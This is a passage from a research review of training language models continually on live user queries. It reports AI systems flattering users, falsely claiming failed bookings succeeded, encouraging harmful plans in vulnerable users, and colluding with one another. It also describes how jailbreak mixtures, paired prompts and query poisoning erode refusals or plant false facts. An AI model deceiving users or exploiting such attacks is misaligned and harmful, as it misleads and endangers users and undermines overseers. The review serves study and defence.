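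The researchers' own method, PeTTA, had an error rate of 24.3 percent on the first visit and 23.0 percent on the last. PeTTA measures how far the classifier's internal features have moved from those of the original, and it slows the updates and strengthens the pull back towards the original as that distance grows.

They also tested the parts of PeTTA separately. Without any restraint, the average error over the 20 visits was 42.6 percent. A fixed penalty on changes to the weights left it almost unchanged, at 42.0 percent. A term that kept the output probabilities close to the original classifier's reduced it to 25.4 percent, and the full method reduced it to 22.8 percent. The output term amounts to a KL penalty against a frozen reference, although it measures the divergence in the opposite direction from GRPO's. A frozen reference can therefore prevent much of the damage on a long stream,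 provided the penalty is strong enough.

Bursts also caused problems for classifiers. *NOTE* (2022) and *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios* (2023) address streams in which similar images arrive together. Many classifiers rescale their internal signals by the averages of the current batch, and a batch of mostly dog images gives misleading averages. On the bunched streams that Hoang and colleagues used, five methods misclassified more than 70 percent of the images on the first visit. Language models normally rescale the signals for each token separately, and GRPO compares only rollouts for the same query, so this problem should not affect language models trained this way. But a burst could still pull the shared weights towards one topic.

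*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that RDumb's accuracy drops sharply after each reset, and that one fixed interval is unlikely to suit every stream. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) instead resets the classifier when its entropy or KL divergence indicates harmful drift. This raised accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points over the fixed schedule on streams of a million images.

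The speed at which these classifiers declined is a poor guide to how soon a language model would fail, because they chose from a fixed list of labels, many of the methods adjusted only a small part of the network, and most of the distortions were artificial. The finding that short tests can miss later failures is more likely to apply to language models. ETA was the best of the earlier methods over 750,000 images but failed on longer streams. The 3,000-step sequence by Hao and colleagues is long for a label-free experiment on a language model, but a provider's loop would have no planned end.

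## Feedback loops between the model and its users

The images in those long streams arrived in the same order whatever the classifier predicted. With user queries, each checkpoint influences the queries that train the next one, because people react to the answers they get. Someone who receives a useless reply may rephrase the question, and may soon learn to phrase every question in the way that works. People also pick up the model's wording, and they stop asking for things it does badly or stop using the model.

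User departures alone can mislead a provider about whether its model is improving. Suppose half the queries are about programming, where the model is right 90 percent of the time, and half are about law, where it is right 60 percent. If 10 percent of the programmers and 30 percent of those with legal questions leave each month, and nobody replaces them, law makes up only 18 percent of the queries after six months. Average accuracy rises from 75 to about 85 percent, although the model is no better at either subject. Law also makes up a shrinking share of the training batches, even though it is where the model is weaker.

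*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared new users' first-day ratings of Meta's assistant with whether they were still active in the second week. A thumbs-down ratio 10 percentage points higher was associated with 7 percent lower odds of staying. This correlation is consistent with bad answers driving people away, but doesn't prove it.

### Retraining on data the model has influenced

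Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it affects the outcome it is meant to predict. A bank, for example, may charge a high interest rate to someone its model considers risky, and the high rate makes default more likely. If $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the distribution of data that appears once a model with weights $\theta$ is in use, repeated retraining follows the rule

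$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

Each round finds the weights with the lowest average loss $\ell$ on the data that the previous model brought about. A model is performatively stable if retraining on its own data returns the same weights. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

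Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the weights, $\beta$ limits how quickly the gradient of the loss can change, and $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss, which determines how firmly the data determine the best weights. The formula means that people's reactions to a change in the model must be weak compared with how firmly the data determine the best model. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, so if this ratio is 0.5, each round at least halves the distance.

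A version of one of their examples shows what stability means. Suppose 70 percent of a group of borrowers would default if the bank forecast a 50 percent risk, and each 10-point increase in the forecast raises the true rate by 2 points. Starting from 50 percent, repeated retraining gives forecasts of 70, 74 and 74.8 percent, and settles at 75. The forecast is then accurate, partly because it has caused some of the defaults. A forecast of 83 percent would have a lower squared error, because it would push the default rate up to about 77 percent and make the outcome easier to predict.

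If any of the assumptions fails, retraining may never settle. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, it alternates forever between two predictions, each of which causes the opposite outcome. Even when retraining converges, the resulting model may still be poor. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case that meets the condition for convergence, but where retraining leads to the model with the highest loss on the data it induces.

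The theorem gives language model providers no assurance. Many different settings of a neural network's weights produce the same outputs, so the loss has no single lowest point and there is no positive $\gamma$ to put in the formula. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) avoids part of this problem by making the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its weights, but it still assumes labeled data. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ of a chatbot's users is also unknown. Finally, the theory assumes that the same model always produces the same data, but people remember earlier versions and change their habits.

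Self-generated rewards can also make a useless model stable. Under majority voting, a model that answers 0 to every question always matches its own majority answer, so training does not change it, whatever its users ask.

### A false premise that wins the vote

Queries often contain the user's opinion. Suppose someone writes that six people can sit around a circular table in 720 ways, counting rotations as the same, and asks the model to confirm it. Six of eight rollouts agree and two correct the mistake. Under majority voting, GRPO gives each agreeing rollout an advantage of +0.58 and each correction −1.73.

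Sycophancy means going along with a user's mistaken view. One update toward sycophancy would hardly matter, but users state many different mistakes, and agreeing with the user fits all of them. The errors in these updates could therefore share a direction, and Wilson and colleagues expect errors to add up instead of cancelling when they do. Later users would meet a more agreeable model, more of their mistakes would win the vote, and fewer users would learn they were wrong.

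This route is an inference, and no published experiment appears to have tested all of it. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) reports that rewards for agreement within a group of responses have not yet been applied to sycophancy. The loop can also run the other way. If six of the eight rollouts had corrected the user, the same rule would have made the model more likely to correct users.

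*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) provides indirect evidence. Africa and Mani fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to have particular faults, then trained them further with seven methods that reward or enforce consistency. Sycophancy fell in only 25 percent of 174 runs. One method sampled three responses and trained on the one with the highest average log-probability per token, which is the quantity used as the trajectory-entropy reward. This method reduced sycophancy in 15 percent of its runs.

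Africa and Mani created the sycophantic models by training them on examples in which users proposed correct answers to arithmetic problems and the model confirmed them. In tests, the models also confirmed wrong answers. A model in a live loop could conceivably learn the same habit from users who are right, since confirming a correct statement would usually win the vote.

This study supports only limited conclusions. It used supervised fine-tuning rather than majority-vote reinforcement learning, and its models were already sycophantic when the consistency training began. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 percentage points in base Llama models but by about zero in versions trained to follow instructions, which are closer to what providers release. Training on a single response per prompt, without scoring or selection, did not increase sycophancy either, which suggests that choosing among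 responses contributed to the increase.

More rollouts won't help if the model's most probable answer accepts the premise. Wang and colleagues found the same for wrong answers in general. Sometimes every rollout repeats the mistake, and training would then leave it in place. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) examined errors on trivia questions and sampled three more answers to each question. All three repeated the mistake for four of nine errors by a DeepSeek model and two of eight by a Claude Sonnet model.

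### Rewarding surprising answers

Mytsyk and colleagues trained a model without labels to resist pressure from users. Each response contains an answer and a prediction of what share of responses will give each answer. The reward, which comes from a survey method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, has one part for accurate predictions and another for answers that are more common than predicted. The second part is $\log(\bar x/\bar y)$, where $\bar x$ is the answer's actual share and $\bar y$ is the geometric mean of its predicted shares.

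Which answer training favours depends on the model's own predictions. In the seating example, 75 percent of the rollouts accept 720. If all eight predicted that 85 percent would accept it, each acceptance receives a reward of about −0.13 and each correction about +0.51. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of −0.58 and +1.73, so training favours the corrections. If the rollouts had predicted 65 percent, acceptance would have been more common than predicted, and training would have favoured it instead.

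On 100 true-or-false test questions, stating a right or wrong opinion in the prompt changed a 3-billion-parameter model's answer 23 percent of the time before training and 4 percent afterwards. The model's accuracy on prompts that stated an opinion rose from 80 to 93 percent. The improvement did not carry over well to other models. With the standard prompt, three of the four others changed their answers slightly more often after training. Each experiment was run only once.

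Two related rewards for agreement, neither with a bonus for rarer answers, brought no significant improvement, and one raised the flip rate by 11 points. Majority voting also rewards agreement without such a bonus, but it uses a different formula, so these results are only a hint that voting would do little against sycophancy.

### When user approval is the reward

The evidence is much stronger on what happens when users supply the reward. Han and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model to predict when users would give an assistant's message the "Love" reaction, which about 0.1 percent of messages received. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on a mix of this reward and separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

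In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a small weight on the Love reward increased Love reactions by 9.7 percent, and a larger weight increased them by 28 percent. The model's tone became more positive and bubbly. Its helpfulness and safety scores fell in offline tests, and helpfulness fell further at the larger weight. When the researchers optimised too hard for the reaction, the model began ending messages with "Bye! Sending Love!" People often use the heart to close a conversation warmly, so the sign-off was a shortcut to the reward, much like Composer's broken tool calls.

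Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied more serious effects with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with users played by another language model, which also rated the replies. Training then made the best-rated behaviour more likely and the worst-rated less likely. The conversations began from 128,000 different openings and covered four uses: therapy-like talks, travel bookings, advice about risky actions and political questions.

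Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, users tended to give bad ratings if the model admitted it, so the model learned to falsely claim that the booking had succeeded. In the therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage violence or drug use by users who wanted encouragement. The same pattern appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

The researchers then made only some users in the therapy-like conversations susceptible, meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. Descriptions of these users contained cues, such as a tendency to depend on the chatbot. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A provider that looked only at average behaviour could easily miss this.

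Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity also failed to detect the harmful behaviour. Scores hardly changed after training, and when 2 percent of users were susceptible, they matched the original model's. Mixing in safety data improved the benchmark scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75 percent of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the lies, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

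The experiment had no real users, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of their simulated ratings were unrealistic. Real people may also give fewer clues about their weaknesses. Williams and colleagues point out that recommender systems trained on user feedback have shown similar incentives to influence people.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case with real users is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's first account of it, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and that the company had relied too much on short-term feedback, without fully considering how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

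OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains that the model update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

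OpenAI's update did well in the offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The company's release process had no test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. The company weighed these impressions against the good test results and released the update.

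The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday as a quick remedy, and on Monday it started returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the A/B tests look good.

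The rollback began about four days after the rollout started. In that time, a training loop with Cursor's five-hour cycle would have produced about 19 more checkpoints, most of them trained on conversations with a sycophantic predecessor.

The later report *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Users in the A/B test had been more likely to come back daily to HH, the internal name for the version that OpenAI released. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that HH was too eager to validate users and keep conversations going.

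The rollback did not remove the problem either. OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly acknowledged that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. The company kept GG to preserve that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, though their reporting does not tie each case to a particular version.

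GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. It was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a target of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. A provider that stops using ratings as a reward can therefore still face pressure from users when deciding which model to release.

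### User ratings and the model's own votes

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a formula that makes it possible to compare the two rewards. Let $p$ be the probability that the model agrees with a user's false belief before training. In the notation of the KL penalty, with $\beta$ again as its coefficient, the optimal policy changes this probability by

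$$p' - p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z},$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over agreeing responses, $m_0$ is its average over the others, and $Z$ is the average over all responses. Agreement increases when agreeing responses tend to have higher rewards, and the effect is small if the model almost always gives the same kind of response. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that learned rewards often favoured agreement.

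Suppose users give a reward of 1 for agreement and 0 for correction, with $\beta = 1$. If the model agrees with a false belief 30 percent of the time, training on user ratings raises this to about 54 percent. Majority voting lowers it to about 14 percent, because most responses correct the user. But if the model starts by agreeing 60 percent of the time, either reward raises this to about 80 percent. Replacing user ratings with majority voting therefore protects corrections only when the model already makes them most of the time.

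Voting also removes the incentive behind the results of Williams and colleagues, because the model earns no extra reward when a lie about a booking fools the customer. The lie could still win the vote if most rollouts contained it, for instance because of earlier training on user ratings.

The drawback is that user complaints no longer affect training. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Such ratings are unreliable for detecting flattery, which people often like, but more reliable for detecting a cancelled flight or a program that crashes. Problems with the GPT-4o update came to light within days, partly because users objected loudly. A provider running a label-free loop would hear the same objections but would have to intervene to stop the training.

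### Narrower questions and answers

Users' views can also become more alike. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a loop in which people learn from a language model that has learned from people, until a population becomes confident in the same false beliefs. In its simulations, such a loop reduces the diversity of views, and the loss is visible before the beliefs become fixed. The study also examined WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and found drops in the variety of concepts around the release of new model versions.

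The evidence from WildChat only partly supports the hypothesis, as the study acknowledges. A new version of the model may attract different people or tasks, which would also change the mix of concepts. The evidence also doesn't come from label-free training, which could plausibly strengthen the effect because majority voting suppresses unusual answers. If users then adopt the common answer and repeat it in their questions, the next rollouts are likely to agree even more.

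*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it also uses data from earlier rounds. A label-free loop could similarly reuse old queries, which would let the provider keep training on legal questions after the people who asked them had stopped using the model. But stored queries include nothing from people who never asked because they expected a bad answer.

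## How the mix of queries changes refusals and reasoning

Users also send requests that a model should refuse. Under majority voting, a refusal can win or lose the vote like any other answer, so training on live queries can change what the model refuses even if nobody intends it to. Khattar and colleagues tested this most directly by adding other kinds of prompts to a set of mathematics problems and running TTRL on the mixture.

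### Harmful requests among mathematics problems

The experiments used five models that could already follow instructions, two from the Qwen family and three from the Llama family. The mathematics problems came from the AMC competitions. In the main experiments, 60 harmful requests were added for every 100 problems, so they made up three-eighths of the mixture. All the harmful requests were jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's refusals, from three collections. One collection, the Llama artifacts, contains prompts that other researchers had tuned against the largest of the Llama models.

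The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Training on mathematics alone changed this rate by six percentage points or less in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and collection. The exception was the 3-billion-weight Llama model, whose rate on the WildJailbreak collection fell from 35 to 5 percent.

Adding harmful requests had larger effects. The table gives the model's attack success rates in percent, before and after training, on requests it had not trained on from the same collection.

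| Model | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Llama artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion weights | 27 → 5 | 41 → 3 | 74 → 0 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 22 → 10 | 36 → 2 | 82 → 94 |
| Llama, 1 billion | 9 → 2 | 6 → 1 | 18 → 0 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 5 → 1 | 35 → 16 | 8 → 0 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 1 → 1 | 3 → 0 | 90 → 88 |

Khattar and colleagues conclude that TTRL strengthens whatever the model already does with the added requests. The larger Qwen model fits this well. It already refused most requests from the first two collections and answered most of the Llama artifacts, and it did both more often after TTRL.

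The evidence is much stronger for refusals than for harmful answers. Models initially answered most of the requests in only three of the 15 cases, and the share they answered rose in just one of those. The smallest Qwen model went from answering 74 percent of the Llama artifacts to answering none. The 3-billion-weight Llama model's drop from 35 to 16 percent is also hard to attribute to the added requests, because training on mathematics alone had lowered that rate to 5 percent.

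### How refusals win votes

Refusals probably gained more than harmful answers did because of how the program extracts answers. It takes the last token of each response as the answer and counts votes for it. Refusals tend to end in the same few stock phrases, while harmful answers end in many different ways. This explanation comes from Khattar and colleagues.

A refusal can also become the pseudo-label when most rollouts comply. Suppose three of eight rollouts refuse and end in the same word, while the other five comply and end in five different words. The refusals' ending has three votes and every other ending has one, so it becomes the pseudo-label. GRPO then gives each refusal an advantage of +1.29 and each harmful answer −0.77. This may have happened to the smallest Qwen model. But if only one rollout in eight refuses, two harmful answers that happen to share a last word are enough to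 outvote it.

A better method of comparing answers could remove this protection. If a provider grouped responses by meaning to train on open-ended queries, harmful answers to the same request might count as agreeing. Training would then reward those answers whenever the model complied more than half the time.

Khattar and colleagues also tried giving the same blank label to every response without a number. In preliminary runs with the larger Qwen model, refusals on JailbreakV-28k increased more as the researchers raised the number of harmful requests from 5 to 60 percent of the number of mathematics problems. This pattern was not consistent across models and collections. Harmful requests probably make up a much smaller share of ordinary traffic than of the queries in the main experiments, so refusals could increase less in ordinary use.

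### Ordinary instructions weaken refusals

Most queries are neither harmful nor mathematical. In another set of runs, Khattar and colleagues replaced the jailbreaks with 50 harmless instructions from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. Attack success on JailbreakV-28k rose from 4 to 20 percent for the 3-billion-weight Llama model, from 9 to 22 percent for the smallest Llama and from 27 to 38 percent for the smallest Qwen. The smaller increases for the other two models, from 22 to 25 percent and from 1 to 3 percent, may be noise, since the first of those models fluctuated between 21 and 25 percent while training on mathematics alone.

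This may be the most worrying result for a provider, because it can occur without an attacker or a harmful request. Khattar and colleagues suggest that training rewarded the models for following instructions, which made them more likely to comply with any request. Earlier research had found that supervised fine-tuning on harmless instruction data caused a similar loss of safety.

But the reward went to responses whose last token matched the most common last token, regardless of how well they followed the instruction. The experiment does not isolate what the models learned from this reward. Training on the same instructions with random rewards would help separate the effect of the votes from the effect of the prompts.

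Training on harmful requests mostly strengthened refusals, while training on harmless instructions weakened them. Real user queries would include both, but Khattar and colleagues report no run that combined them, so it is unclear whether a small number of refused requests would offset the effect of many harmless ones.

### Two requests in one prompt

The largest increase in harmful answers came from prompts that paired a harmful request with a mathematics problem. For these prompts, the vote depends on the answer to the problem. Suppose four of eight rollouts answer both parts and reach the same number, one answers both but reaches a different number, and three refuse. The shared number wins with four votes to three for refusal, so GRPO gives the four matching rollouts an advantage of +1 and the others −1. Training is meant to reward the mathematics, but it also makes the four harmful answers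 more likely and the three refusals less likely.

The largest Llama model's attack success rate on JailbreakV-28k rose from about 1 percent to 45 percent after it trained on such prompts. In an earlier workshop version of the study, Khattar and colleagues report that the rate for the larger Qwen model rose from 23 to nearly 35 percent.

The effect depended on which harmful requests the prompts contained. The 45 percent figure came from prompts built with the Llama artifacts, most of which that model already answered. With JailbreakV-28k requests, which it nearly always refused, the rate rose for about 100 steps and then returned to its original level. The larger Qwen model also answered most of the Llama artifact requests when they came alone, but prompts built with them did not make it more harmful.

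Khattar and colleagues tested a simple defence that gives every rollout a reward of zero if the winning answer is not a number, so that the query does not change the model. When they added ordinary jailbreaks to the training data of the smallest Qwen model, the defence prevented the loss in mathematics, but also the gain in refusals. It failed against the paired prompts on both Qwen models because the winning answer was a number.

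On live traffic, the filter would also exclude most requests, including those for cover letters and summaries. That would limit the damage from harmless instructions, but it would leave little traffic to learn from.

### The loss in mathematics

Every mixture reduced the benefit of training on mathematics. The table below shows accuracy on the AMC problems, in percent. The fourth column gives the range across the three collections of harmful requests.

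| Model | Before training | Mathematics alone | With harmful requests | With harmless instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion weights | 8.0 | 14.8 | 10.7–13.3 | 14.4 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 24.0 | 37.7 | 32.3–36.0 | 33.7 |
| Llama, 1 billion | 6.2 | 10.8 | 1.2–6.1 | 6.2 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 22.0 | 31.5 | 18.1–21.7 | 16.9 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 6.5 | 14.0 | 0.0–9.0 | 9.5 |

Khattar and colleagues call this loss the reasoning tax. Both Qwen models still improved, but the Llama models ended below their starting accuracy in eight of the nine runs with harmful requests. With the paired prompts, accuracy fell to 19.1 percent for the larger Qwen model and 3.3 percent for the largest Llama model.

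A possible cause, seen in the training logs, is that the models' responses became less varied and repeated the same phrases in solutions to unrelated problems. The smallest Llama model often called a question a classic problem and answered 0, much like the model that answered 0 to questions about sugar and wheels. Stock refusals can spread across prompts in the same way.

Training on fewer mathematics problems may explain part of the loss in accuracy. The researchers lengthened these runs from 250 to 350 steps so that the models would see as many mathematics problems as before. But three-eighths of the prompts came from elsewhere, so matching the earlier number would have taken 400 steps, and the models probably saw about an eighth fewer problems. That shortfall might explain a smaller gain, but not why accuracy fell below its starting level.

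### Limits of the experiment

The runs had no KL penalty. They also repeated a small set of prompts about 20 times, which encourages the sharpening that He and colleagues describe. A provider with a strong penalty and mostly new queries might see slower changes. The experiment also cannot show how a much larger model would respond.

The safety measure has two weaknesses. It relies on a single automated judge, Llama Guard 3, and a low attack success rate doesn't distinguish a model that refuses politely from one that has started producing useless stock phrases. Some of the apparent gain in safety could therefore be a loss of ability. People could settle this by reading a sample of the responses.

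Some of the study's figures also differ between its tables or versions. The smallest Llama model starts at 20 percent on WildJailbreak in one table and 6 percent in another. The largest Llama's accuracy after training on mathematics alone is reported as either 14.0 or 11.0 percent. With JailbreakV-28k requests added, the larger Qwen model reaches 35.0 percent on mathematics in the March 2026 version but 29.6 percent in the January version by Khattar and colleagues. Differences of a few points therefore mean little. Changes from 36 to 2 percent or from 4 to 20 percent are much too large to dismiss because of these inconsistencies, but they still need to be replicated.

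### Safety after training on self-made tasks

Refusals can also weaken when the reward comes from an outside checker. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested four models of 7 or 14 billion weights trained with Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model writes and solves its own coding tasks. A Python interpreter checks the solutions. After training, the models' share of safe responses on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, had fallen by between 4.5 and 7.8 percentage points.

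Refusals fell further on requests for malicious code. One coding model's refusal rate dropped from 31.3 to 0.6 percent, and the other's from 32.5 to 5.0 percent. Shao and colleagues report that safety fell even when the self-made tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. The decline was gradual in the two models they tracked over 200 steps. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's score on HarmBench from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its original 64.0.

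These were base and coding models whose refusals were already weak, so a finished assistant's refusals might weaken less. But the group also tested SEAgent, which operates a computer and trains on tasks chosen in response to its own failures. It completed 39.5 percent of unsafe tasks before this training and 55.3 percent afterwards.

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2026) reports more encouraging results for rewards from an outside checker. Models in its experiments could improve at reasoning while keeping or strengthening their refusals on five safety benchmarks. It also derives upper bounds on the loss of safety when a KL constraint limits training.

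A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, shows how such a bound can work. If the KL divergence between the old and new models on a given prompt is $D$, the probability of a harmful answer can change by at most

$$\sqrt{D/2}.$$

A divergence of 0.02 therefore allows a change of at most 10 percentage points. This limit applies only to prompts on which $D$ is 0.02 or less.

The KL penalty cannot fully explain why some models kept their refusals, because Khattar and colleagues used no such penalty and training on mathematics alone still barely changed how often attacks succeeded. The kind of task may matter more. Writing code on request or following instructions may teach a model to carry out whatever request it receives, while solving competition problems teaches it little about when to comply. None of these studies compares the tasks under otherwise equal conditions.

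### Similar changes with fixed weights

The effects in the TTRL and Absolute-Zero experiments came from weight updates. Stored notes on earlier work can also change an agent's behavior while its weights stay fixed.

Shao and colleagues tested this with a coding agent built on a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model. The agent worked through software tasks for three rounds and wrote down reusable strategies. Before this, it refused 99.4 percent of requests for malicious code. With the strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4 percent. Adding an instruction to treat the strategies only as references raised the refusal rate to 66.9 percent.

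In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models memories from harmless tasks, and attacks then succeeded more often against all of them. For GPT-4o operating a web browser, the attack success rate rose from 37 to 51 percent. When the researchers replaced the memories with additional instructions of the same length, the rate was 38 percent, so longer prompts alone do not seem to cause the increase.

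The memories mostly described how to complete tasks, and Zhao and colleagues argue that this encouraged the agents to act when they should have refused. Storing refusals as well limited the rise in attack success, but it also made agents fail more harmless tasks. The balance between completed tasks and refusals therefore matters for memory too, although memory involves no vote or reward.

Memory can also make a model drop a useful habit. In one experiment in *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a model could solve mathematics problems directly, with a penalty of 0.2 points, or use a coding tool, with a penalty of 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. Using the tool therefore improved the expected score only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than about 42 percentage points on an easy problem, or 10 on a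 hard one.

The researchers first trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO to use the tool. They then fixed its weights and added zero to five rounds of easy problems, with the results, to its prompt. With no added rounds, the model used the tool on 57.3 percent of hard problems and solved 59.2 percent. After five rounds, it used the tool on 17.2 percent and solved 45.2 percent. A version without the GRPO training fell less, from 54.8 to 50.3 percent correct, so the training had not made the habit of using the tool last.

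In the same study, eight agents played a game in which collusion benefited them only if enough of them joined in. Each agent could see what the others had done in earlier rounds. Training against collusion reduced it at first, from 76.8 to 35.7 percent in the version that required four participants. Over three rounds, however, collusion spread when it required two or four participants and declined when it required six or eight.

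In a separate bargaining game, agents trained to stay in their assigned roles rarely violated them throughout six rounds. The effects of past training can therefore last in some settings, and a history of failed collusion can even strengthen them.

Newer models show the same problem. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna as personal assistants that could revise their own instructions, memory or tools. The revised agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests that the original agents all passed. But the researchers had searched for tests with this pattern, so the figures do not estimate how often such failures occur.

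Across all the candidate tests, which give a fairer comparison, agents that revised themselves failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32 percent), compared with 833 (24 percent) for those that did not. Some of the failures occurred because the agent took a rule that had been useful in an earlier task, such as including every available detail, and applied it where the information was private.

### Separating weight updates from conversation history

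A service that trains on conversations may change both the weights and the text in the prompt, which makes it hard to tell which change weakened a refusal. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* addresses this by sending four models the same series of increasingly harmful queries with weight updates switched on and off. On average, the models answered the final harmful request in 34 percent of cases without updates and 47 percent with them.

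In another test, the models answered the same queries but were trained on harmless or unrelated text instead. This removed most of the increase, so the content of the training text mattered. This result does not contradict the loss of refusals that Khattar and colleagues found with harmless instructions, because each session in this test had only 11 updates and used a different training method.

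## Deliberate poisoning through queries

Researchers chose the harmful queries in those experiments, but when a model trains on live traffic, anyone can write queries to change the answers other people get. Hostile users have targeted public chatbots before. In March 2016, Microsoft withdrew its Twitter chatbot Tay within a day of its launch after it posted offensive messages, which the company blamed on a coordinated attack.

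### What an attacker controls and needs

The attacker considered here is an ordinary user who chooses queries and can open many accounts, but does not write the model's responses, set the reward rule or see other people's queries. Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argue for similar limits in research on image classifiers in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*. An outsider normally cannot read the current weights of a model that keeps changing, or supply all of its inputs. Experiments that let the attacker do either may exaggerate the danger.

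The attack works only if the provider selects the attacker's queries for training, the reward favours the answer the attacker wants, and the change carries over to questions that other people ask in their own words.

An attacker can probably get queries into the training data more easily when the reward comes from user ratings, because few people leave any. Suppose a service receives 10 million queries a day and users rate one in a thousand. An attacker who sends 1,000 more queries and rates every response supplies about 9 percent of the rated data. A label-free loop that draws 10,000 queries at random from all traffic would pick about one of the attacker's. This protection weakens if the provider selects queries by topic or difficulty, since an attacker can write queries to match.

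It is also harder for an attacker to get a chosen answer rewarded when users don't rate responses. An attacker who can rate responses can approve that answer whenever it appears, even if that is only occasionally. Under majority voting, the answer has to be more common than the others in a set of rollouts that the attacker never sees. If the model gives a false answer 30 percent of the time and the true one otherwise, the false answer gets a majority in only about 6 percent of sets of eight rollouts, and almost never in sets of 64. Most of the attacker's queries would therefore strengthen the true answer.

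If the wording of a query makes the false answer the most probable one, more rollouts do not help the provider, as with the wrong majorities that Wang and colleagues describe. A query that dictates the answer may fail to poison the model, because GRPO leaves the weights unchanged when all rollouts agree.

Prompts that paired harmful requests with mathematics problems showed that the behaviour an attacker wants can be something other than the answer the program extracts.

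A self-generated reward gives the attacker one clear advantage once a false answer starts to reach other users. Some of those users may recognise that it is false, and in a loop based on ratings their complaints would count against it. In a label-free loop, once the false answer wins the vote on ordinary questions, every honest user who asks one of them provides another update in its favour, so the attacker could stop sending queries.

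### False facts from ordinary accounts

The closest experiment to this kind of attack used ratings. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied a user who can choose a prompt and rate the response but cannot write it. They mainly used Zephyr-7B-beta, which has 7 billion weights, and checked their results on a Qwen model of similar size. The usual training set had 2,000 examples, 10 percent of them poisoned and the rest from a public dataset of ordinary feedback.

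The simulated attacker tried to make the model present invented entities, such as a fictional animal, as real, to plant false financial news, and to make the model write code that skips a standard security check. The attacker's prompts led the model to produce this content in some responses and an acceptable answer in others. Positive ratings for the wanted content then became training data.

Hillel and colleagues first measured the effect of the training when the attacker had direct access to the data. When they inserted false statements as approved answers to ordinary questions, the model chose the falsehood in 97 percent of multiple-choice trials and repeated it in 93 percent of open-ended ones. Its score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, fell only from 63.2 to 62.9 percent, so a provider that checked only such a score would not have noticed the problem.

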